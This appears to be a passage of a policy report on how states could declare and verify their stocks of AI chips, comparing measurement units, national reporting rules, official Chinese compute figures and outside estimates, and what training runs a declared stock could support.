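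The formula works less well when a new chip is faster at only one precision. Nvidia's newer GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 10,000 trillion for the GB200, the version of the B200 for large racks. The GB300's TPP is therefore 60,000 instead of 40,000, but it is no faster at 16 bits. A researcher commenting on the LessWrong essay made the more basic objection that if a program needs only 4-bit numbers but runs on 64-bit arithmetic, weighting by bits credits it with 16 times as much work for the same result.

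A minimum score in TPP can also leave out useful chips. The H20 scores 2,368, less than half the American limit of 4,800 for a single chip. If the declaration used only that limit, State B could leave out all of its half a million H20s, which supply 8 percent of its FLOP/s but 38 percent of its memory bandwidth. The states could include these chips by counting any chip above either 4,800 TPP or 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The United States made a similar correction in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

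### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave most countries an allotment of computing capacity, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sorts countries into three tiers. The first tier, the United States and 18 close partners, had no national quota. Countries in the third, which included China and Russia, could expect to be refused export licenses. Each country in the second tier received 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States security commitments could get up to twice as much, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

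State B's stock would fill about 18 of these allotments and State A's about 43.

The accounting was close to what a declaration would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that exports would count against a country's allotment from 1 January 2025. The bureau also set up a public dashboard showing each country's allotment and the TPP it had licensed so far. But the dashboard would have missed part of each country's stock. Once a data centre company obtained a special authorisation, it got its own allotment, and its imports no longer counted against the host country's. The figures also covered only American-controlled exports, so they would have left out chips that a country made itself.

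The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration began to withdraw it and told officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule showed that a government could write national computing limits in TPP, but not how well that unit would work as new chips came out over several years.

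### Memory bandwidth

FLOP/s and the two units derived from it measure how fast a chip calculates, but a chip running a finished model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why with a model of inference that splits each request into two stages. The chips first process the whole input at once, then write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the data movement take, and uses the longer time.

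Its main example is a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The rack's combined bandwidth is 576 TB/s, so it can read all the parameters from memory in about 0.87 milliseconds. It must read them once to process the input and again for every token of the answer. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes at least 0.87 seconds, however fast the chips calculate.

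Several requests can share each memory read. Suppose the rack handles 100 requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. By Epoch AI's formulas, the input stage needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of data movement. The output stage needs about 920 milliseconds of data movement and at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic. Arithmetic therefore limits the input stage, and memory bandwidth limits the output stage.

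That explains why the H20 can be quite good at generating answers despite its low FLOP/s. It has 15 percent of an H100's 16-bit FLOP/s but 19 percent more memory bandwidth. In the comparison between the two states, A has 2.4 times the other state's FLOP/s but only 1.4 times its memory bandwidth.

Bandwidth isn't always the limit on inference, though. An operator can overlap the two stages by starting on new inputs while earlier answers wait for data. In Epoch AI's example, arithmetic becomes the limit again once the rack serves about 870 requests at once, or only 130 if the inputs are 25,000 tokens long. A busy cloud provider could therefore need more FLOP/s where a quieter one would need more bandwidth.

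Epoch AI also compared its formulas with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips. The formulas fit best when they assumed that the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The low bandwidth figure partly reflects time the chips spend sending data to each other. A total in TB/s may therefore exaggerate what the hardware can do even more than a total in FLOP/s does. The ratio of 1.4 between A and B holds in practice only if Huawei's chips lose about the same share of their peak performance as Nvidia's do, and the test runs included no Huawei chips.

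The usual bandwidth figure also covers only separate memory chips placed next to the processor. The LessWrong essay points out that Groq's LPU, a chip for inference, has none of this memory and would score zero. It keeps its data on the processor itself and can move 150 TB/s. If a declaration counted that figure, 50,000 LPUs would provide 7.5 million TB/s, slightly more than all of State A's chips. A count of zero badly understates such a stock, but the full bandwidth probably overstates it, because each LPU holds less than a gigabyte and an operator needs hundreds of them to run one large model.

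### Electric power

A state could instead declare how many megawatts its AI data centres can use. Power has a practical advantage over the other units because substations and cooling equipment are large enough for a rival to see from outside. But efficiency improves so quickly that a megawatt does not represent a fixed amount of computing. A benchmark from the research firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing software to measure how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reported that, in the first results, Nvidia's GB300 rack served 61,400 agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for the older H200.

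State A's million H100s use about 700 megawatts at full load, at 700 watts each. If A replaced them with 700,000 B200s, which use 1,000 watts each, the declared power would stay the same, but peak speed would rise from 989 to 1,575 EFLOP/s. Measuring by power would also make a country whose chips waste electricity look stronger than one with better chips.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

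Neither FLOP/s nor memory bandwidth fully explains how much better new systems are at inference. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, compared Nvidia's Rubin chip with the GB200 in a post it wrote partly with Nvidia. Rubin has 5 times the GB200's 4-bit FLOP/s and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, but it handled 7.8 times as much agent work per chip at the same speed for each user.

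Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index because of gaps like this. Bogaart and colleagues give the reason briefly: inference can improve far more than FLOP/s suggests. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the index in November, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Epoch AI fixes the work to be done. It uses agentic workloads, in which a model carries out a long task and usually has to keep a lot of earlier text in memory.
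2. It estimates how much of this work each type of chip can handle, taking into account memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.
3. It allows for a trade-off between the number of requests a chip serves at once, the speed each user gets, and the chip's total output. Serving more requests raises the total but slows down each user.
4. It expresses the result in GB300-equivalents, so a chip with half the capacity of a GB300 scores 0.5.

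By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Memory size probably explains much of the difference. Based on Epoch AI's May model, one request with 128,000 tokens of input needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory in addition to the parameters. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500, which leaves room for about 31 requests, or 4 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, enough for about 4,500 requests, or 63 per chip. Each read of the parameters serves all of those requests, so the larger memory makes far better use of the bandwidth.

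The connections between chips also affect capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, though both use the same silicon. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article by the investment firm Wing VC, cites a larger gap from SemiAnalysis. A B200 running another model produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

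The million H100s in State A's declaration would count as 400,000 GB300s by 8-bit speed but only 40,000 by the index. A country could have filled the American allotment of 790 million TPP with either 50,000 H100s or 13,000 GB300s, but by the index the GB300s would have had between six and seven times the inference capacity. The growth of world totals also depends on the measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth with a 2.6× increase in computing capacity.

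The index is clearly better than FLOP/s for analysts studying inference, but it would be an awkward unit for a treaty because each score depends on the workload Epoch AI chose. Nexithon Technologies gives results for a Rubin rack that produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests at once (32 per user), but only 804 with five (161 per user). Two governments could disagree for a long time about which result should count as the rack's capacity.

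Software can change inference speed without any change in the hardware. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X chip served one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after three software changes. Extra storage can have a similar effect. WEKA and Nebius, which sell AI infrastructure, added shared storage to an eight-chip server so that it could reuse data from earlier in a session, and its output rose 3.7 times. If a treaty capped inference capacity, better software could suddenly push a country over the limit.

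### Units for different purposes, and a list by chip model

The best unit depends on what the official wants to know.

| Purpose | Unit |
|---|---|
| Comparing capacity to train models | Dense 16-bit FLOP/s |
| Comparing capacity to run models | Memory bandwidth as a rough guide; a fixed-workload index for closer analysis |
| Setting a legal threshold for a chip | TPP, with a second test for memory bandwidth |
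| Making a rough estimate from outside | Electric power |
| Giving the public one number | H100-equivalents, with the precision stated |

A list by chip model would let the recipient calculate all of these. State A's list would need only two lines, one for 1 million H100s and one for 0.5 million B200s. Anyone with the chips' specifications could convert it to EFLOP/s or TB/s, or later to a better unit if one came along. An official who had received such a list in January 2025 could have applied much of the November 2026 index to it, but could not have done so with a single total in TPP.

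Besides the model name, each entry in the list should state how many chips the fast connections link together. Nvidia rates a B200 at 2,250 TFLOP/s in an eight-chip server but 2,500 in a 72-chip rack, which would change State A's total by 125 EFLOP/s, and SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI found much larger differences for inference. The states would also need to agree on a table of speeds, bandwidths and memory sizes, particularly for chips that a country makes for its own use and doesn't sell abroad. For the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, You and colleagues found specifications from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s for different versions. For a million chips, that is a difference of 120 EFLOP/s, more than all of State B's H20s contribute.

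Even with a list, the states would need to choose a unit if they wanted to set a limit or say who is ahead. State A might prefer memory bandwidth to look less dominant, and State B might prefer it to look stronger. But they could agree on the list first and argue about the unit afterwards. The larger obstacle may be that a list discloses more than a total. State B would have to reveal how many chips its own industry had produced and how much it still depended on Nvidia, and its rivals could use both facts to decide which exports to block next.

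## Compiling the national total

To list chips by model, a government needs reports from the companies that have them. Manufacturers know what they sold, but they often lose track of a chip once a distributor or server builder has it. The government would need to legally require owners to report, set one cut-off date for everyone, and assign an office to compare the reports and remove duplicates.

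### Collecting the reports

The owner is the best one to report chips, because it has the invoices and knows which models it bought. If operators and tenants reported too, the same chips could be counted several times. Epoch AI recorded plans for a cluster of about 300,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle would lease to Microsoft, which would then rent it to OpenAI. If all three companies reported the cluster, the government would count about 900,000 chips. Operators could still send a list of whose equipment is in their buildings. The office would use these lists to check the owners' reports, without adding them to the total, and could settle most disputes by checking serial numbers.

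Suppose State A, from the earlier example, starts with reports covering 1.79 million chips.

| Step | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports received | 1,180,000 | 610,000 |
| Remove chips that two companies reported | −200,000 | −120,000 |
| Remove chips installed after the cut-off date | −10,000 | −20,000 |
| Add an estimate for owners who did not report | +30,000 | +30,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

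Leaving in the duplicates would add 468 EFLOP/s, or 22 percent, to A's peak speed. The estimate for missing owners is much smaller, at 97 EFLOP/s. If that estimate could be wrong by half in either direction, A should declare 2,114 EFLOP/s, give or take about 50. For State B, the disagreement over the speed of its Ascend 910Cs adds a further 20 EFLOP/s of uncertainty.

A government can check the total against sales records. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing its revenue from AI chips by their prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's by October 2025. A government could order Nvidia to provide the exact numbers. These would not match the owners' reports, because some chips will have gone abroad and others will not yet have been installed. The difference can be large. A Chinese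 white paper translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts China's computing capacity in 2021 at 140 EFLOP/s when counted by infrastructure, but 202 EFLOP/s when counted by equipment, including servers shipped over six years.

Companies will want their figures kept secret. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. A list by chip model could reveal a company's figures, because some models have only one large owner. A line for Trainium2 chips, for example, would effectively reveal how many Amazon has. The government could combine the chips that Amazon and Google design for themselves into one line, and give their total speed and memory bandwidth so that the recipient could still convert the line to other units. If the government published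 only a summary, as the United States did under New START, commercial competitors would not see the detailed figures, but the rival government still would.

### American rules on reporting clusters

The United States came fairly close to a reporting duty. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

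The order did not specify a numerical precision for its threshold, which is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 51,000 at 8 bits. Both figures are thousands of times the limit of 16 H100s in the 2025 draft treaty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, as the leading system in March 2025. The reports would have given the government a list of the very largest sites, but their total would have missed most of the country's chips. The high threshold made sense for the order's purpose, which was to find out who could train the most powerful models.

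In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and extended them to clusters that companies planned to acquire within six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the order "now-repealed".

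China's government doesn't publish a national total. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) attributes this to private ownership and the different standards companies use to measure their equipment. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year, but not their number of AI chips.

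### China's official figure

China publishes a total. On 20 October 2026, an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that the country had 2,592 EFLOP/s of "intelligent computing power" at the end of September, 146 percent more than a year earlier. Zhou and Zhao (2026) reported the announcement for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. CSET explains in a translator's note that the term usually means computing power designed for training or running AI models.

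Several sources report the ministry's earlier figures. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the figure for the end of 2024, and Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) gives the one for June 2025. China Daily's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives the figure for the end of 2025, The Star gives the one for March 2026, and the website of the Digital China Summit (2026) gives the one for June 2026. The table converts these figures to H100 equivalents at 16-bit precision. The figure for September 2025 is calculated from the growth rate the ministry announced a year later.

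| Date | EFLOP/s | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | probably a different measure |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The ministry probably changed its measure, because China can't have built almost eight times its existing capacity in the first half of 2025. In May 2025 Strider and SCSP (2025), an intelligence company and an American think tank, still gave the official goal for that year as 105 EFLOP/s, which fits with the previous December's figure of 90 but not with June's 788. Tao labels the June figure as 16-bit. If the older figures were for 32-bit arithmetic, that could account for the jump, since an H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at ordinary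 32-bit arithmetic. A rival who compared the two figures without knowing about such a change would have seen an alarming build-up.

CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, also describes the March 2026 figure as 16-bit. Zhou and Zhao don't state the precision of the September figure or break it down by chip or owner. If the measure is the same, China added 407 EFLOP/s between June and September, the equivalent of about 4,500 H100s a day. An office that mixed reports from the beginning and end of that quarter could easily be off by 200 EFLOP/s.

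CGTN reported that more than 80 percent of the March capacity was in eight national hubs, and that a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing had connected 1.37 million PFLOP/s (1,370 EFLOP/s), or 73 percent of the total. The figure for the rest presumably came from reports by companies or local governments, which are harder to check.

Critics have raised two main objections to the figure. One is that low precision makes it look bigger. A South China Morning Post article in The Star reports that the ministry's March total was over 6,000 times the Chinese capacity in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and that some experts suspected a "dark pool" of undisclosed computing. But the Top500 uses higher-precision arithmetic, and the article estimates that the 1,882 EFLOP/s would fall to between 120 and 230 by that standard. The ranking also depends on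 owners submitting their machines, and its co-founder Jack Dongarra said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced ones. The factor of 6,000 is therefore very weak evidence of hidden AI chips. State A's total is also in 16-bit FLOP/s, so it can be compared with the ministry's figure without such a conversion.

The other criticism is that some of the capacity is unused. ChinaTalk notes that reports of idle computing centres in China have appeared since early 2024. Their chips still belong in a declaration because their owners could use them, but a rival shouldn't assume that every declared chip is in use.

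An outside estimate suggests that the official figure is about right, or at least not wildly inflated. ChinaTalk estimated that China had 1.82 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies, 904,000 made in China and 452,000 smuggled in. The ministry's figure for the end of 2025, 1.61 million, is between that total and the 1.36 million that remain when smuggled chips are excluded. The comparison can't settle whether the ministry counted smuggled chips, because the uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the gap between them.

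### Outside estimates of national shares

Outsiders have estimated each country's share of the world's AI computing from whatever they can observe. They agree that the United States is far ahead but disagree on how far.

| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cluster data, May 2025 | Large clusters that researchers could identify | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI's import data, October 2026 | Chips delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
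| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Chips inside China | not estimated | 9% |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | The same, plus chips rented abroad | not estimated | 14% |

The percentages for ChinaTalk divide its estimates by the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole world.

Pilz and colleagues built the original cluster dataset from 500 AI supercomputers. It covers only systems that were disclosed or that researchers found, and coverage varies by country. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same data and warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. China's 15 percent share could still be too high if the dataset missed a larger fraction of the American stock than of the Chinese stock.

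The import data are based on chips rather than buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the source as customs records from around the world combined with data on domestic production, so the Chinese share includes chips made in China. The data should include chips in small and secret data centres, as long as the chips crossed a border openly. They are also more recent. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, more than 70 percent of the capacity delivered by October 2026 would have arrived after May 2025. Both Chinese shares could therefore be correct if China received about 8 percent of the later deliveries. This is plausible because the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025.

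Customs records can also be unreliable. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would count over $3 billion worth of servers in Malaysia instead of China.

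The American lead over China looks much smaller when measured by data centre power capacity than by chip imports. In September 2026 *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, a lead of only 2.3 to 1, whereas Epoch AI's import data suggest 7 to 1. The gigawatt totals include ordinary data centres with few AI chips, and Chinese AI chips generally do less computing per watt. The paper also reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so an official shouldn't rely on any single estimate.

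ChinaTalk is unusually open about its uncertainty, giving a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents around its estimate of 2.8 million. That estimate includes about 1 million rented abroad.

| Part of ChinaTalk's estimate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
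| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Sum | 1,748,500 | 2,842,000 | 4,815,000 |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. This is too wide if the errors are unrelated, because all four parts are unlikely to be very low or very high at once. Squaring the four errors on each side, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a range of about 2.2 million to 4.0 million. But errors can be related. For example, if Chinese companies that could not smuggle chips rented more abroad, a high figure for smuggled chips would tend to go with a low figure for rented ones. A state that declares an error range should therefore explain how it combined the parts.

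### A ranking that counted planned sites

TRG Datacenters' ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, shows how wrong a national total can be. It credited the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million. The ten countries in its table total 79 million, about four times the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world several months later.

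The ranking used 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset, which also lists sites that companies have only announced. Epoch AI marks these sites as "planned", but the ranking doesn't separate them from working clusters. The largest planned sites in the dataset add up to almost the same totals as the ranking's.

| Country | Total in the ranking | Planned sites in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | at least 36.6 million |
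| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | at least 22.5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | at least 7.1 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million | at least 2.4 million |

The ranking evidently counted these plans as installed chips. More than half of the American total came from a single Meta campus that Epoch AI rated "unlikely" and described as a rumour. South Korea's entire total came from one project planned for 2028.

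The UAE's figure probably also counts some chips twice. One entry is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, with 20 million H100-equivalents. Another, with 2.5 million, is the second phase of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI notes is part of the same campus. Each later phase in the dataset seems to include the earlier ones, so adding the phases together overstates even the planned capacity.

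Dividing the UAE's listed computing capacity by its number of chips would have exposed the mistake. The ranking's own text gives the UAE just over 188,000 AI chips, so each would have to be as fast as about 120 H100s, while a B200 is as fast as 2.3 H100s.

China ranked seventh, behind India, with 400,000 H100-equivalents, although the ministry's figure for June 2025 was equivalent to 800,000. Including planned clusters in the total favours countries that announce their plans. The Federal Reserve's staff put planned clusters in a separate chart and left China out of it because they knew too little about Chinese projects.

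Strider and SCSP had a similar problem with their count of Chinese sites. They found more than 750 EFLOP/s of "projected" capacity and compared it with the official goal of 105 EFLOP/s, but the projection included centres that China had only announced. The two figures may also be stated at different numerical precisions.

Forecasts can be too low as well. Tao cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that China would reach 1,037 EFLOP/s by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. The ministry reported 1,590 for the end of 2025, and by September 2026 its total was already within 7 percent of the 2028 forecast. According to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), the ministry's own target is almost four times the September total.

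A rival would find plans for new sites useful, and a state could declare them in a separate list with their expected opening dates. For a half-finished site, the main total should include only the chips already installed.

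## Estimating what AI a state could build

A rival that receives a list of another state's chips will want to know what models that state could train with them. An official can work out the largest likely training run in a few steps, but predicting how good the resulting model would be is much harder.

### From a stock to a training run

The computing in a training run is the product of four numbers:

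training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Chips lose much of the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other. The estimates in the table are based on the assumption that each state uses a tenth of its stock for one 90-day run at 35 percent utilisation.

| Step | State A | State B |
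|---|---|---|
| Whole stock, 16-bit | 2,114 EFLOP/s | 874 EFLOP/s |
| One-tenth of the stock | 211 EFLOP/s | 87 EFLOP/s |
| At 35 percent utilisation | 74 EFLOP/s | 31 EFLOP/s |
| Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) | 5.75 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

Researchers often estimate training FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, State A could train a trillion-parameter model on about 96 trillion tokens, and State B could train one of the same size on about 40 trillion.

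A utilisation of 35 percent is fairly optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. It assumes only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. State B would probably do worse than State A, because most of B's computing comes from Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. If B achieved 20 percent, its run would shrink to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and A's lead would grow from 2.4-fold to 4.2-fold.

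State B could make up for its slower chips by training for longer. It would need 218 days to match what State A does in 90. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A 218-day run is within that limit, although A could extend its own run too.

A tenth of a country's chips is a large share for one training run, because most chips are used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025. A government could raise the share in an emergency by diverting chips from other uses.

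The final run is also a small part of the work. Before it starts, a company runs experiments, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

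If State A's developers had OpenAI's ratio of total compute to final-run compute, the whole project would take about ten times as many chip-hours as the final run and would occupy a tenth of the stock for two and a half years. At MiniMax's ratio, the same chips would be busy for about 13 months. An official who assumes that a rival can go straight to the final run will expect the model far too early, unless the rival already knows what works.

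### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. State A's run would be slightly larger, and State B's about half the size.

The next table compares the computing used to train AI models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI. The last column applies the assumptions used for States A and B.

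| Model | Country | Release | Training FLOP | Index score | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 7,800 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | 12,000 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | 186,000 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 25,000 |
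| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 2,200 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as GPT-5 and Grok 4 roughly half a year after them. It used about 1/11 of GPT-5's training computing and 1/86 of Grok 4's. Epoch AI calls its training figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the error ranges on the scores are about ten points wide, so the order of the last four models is uncertain. But a factor of 86 is too large to be an estimation error.

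State B would need only a quarter of one percent of its stock to repeat Kimi K2.5's final run. The tenth it sets aside in the example could train 41 such models. A declared total of this size can therefore rule out very little except models close to the best in the world.

The best models may have been trained with much more computing than any in the table. Epoch AI has no training figures for most of the newest American models. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so companies have probably completed larger runs than Grok 4's without disclosing them.

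### What more computing buys

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to data on many models, that predicts how performance improves as training computing grows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted one to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by the share of questions, y, that a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Their equation is, in simplified form:

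ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(training FLOP) + period + developer + model

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term covers improvements that spread through the whole field over time. The developer term covers a company's own methods and data, and the model term covers whatever remains.

With ten times the computing, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 2.2, so a model that got 50 percent of the questions right would get 69 percent. State A's advantage over State B is only 2.4-fold, which would raise a score of 50 percent to between 57 and 58 percent, or a score of 80 percent to 84 percent.

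Differences in skill can easily outweigh such an advantage. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after accounting for developer and release period, models near the bottom of the efficiency range would need 41 times as much computing to match those near the top.

Computing predicts performance better among the leading models than among models in general. It explains 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models and 45 percent among those from ten major developers. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to computing. Over the period they studied, the top model's training computing grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method contributed only a factor of 7.5. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to computing.

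That is the best statistical evidence for counting chips, but the figure for the best models comes from breaking down the scores of just two, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The data also end only six months after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing. An official who used the 2025 equation to rank the models in the table above would put Grok 4 far ahead of the rest.

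### The United States and China

The country with the most AI chips also has the best AI. About 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, and its companies lead on overall capability. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the capabilities index, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

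But the lead is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier. China had received only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

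Another case in Raschka's comparison poses an even bigger problem for predicting capability from chips. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips alone had about as much computing capacity as China's ministry reported for the whole country. Amazon can't use all of its capacity to train its own models because it rents much of it to customers, but it was still three months behind a Chinese company with far fewer chips.

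The size of China's lag depends on the test. On the capabilities index, Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, and a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

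Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is quoted in 4o4-ai's summary of his *My bets on open models, mid-2026* as saying that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. But he was surprised that closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had.

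All these comparisons use released models, and a state may have better ones. American companies could have reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score privately well before they published a model at that level. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Its staff presumably still have the stronger version, so tests of the released model would understate what China could do in cybersecurity.

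### Turning a gap in computing into months

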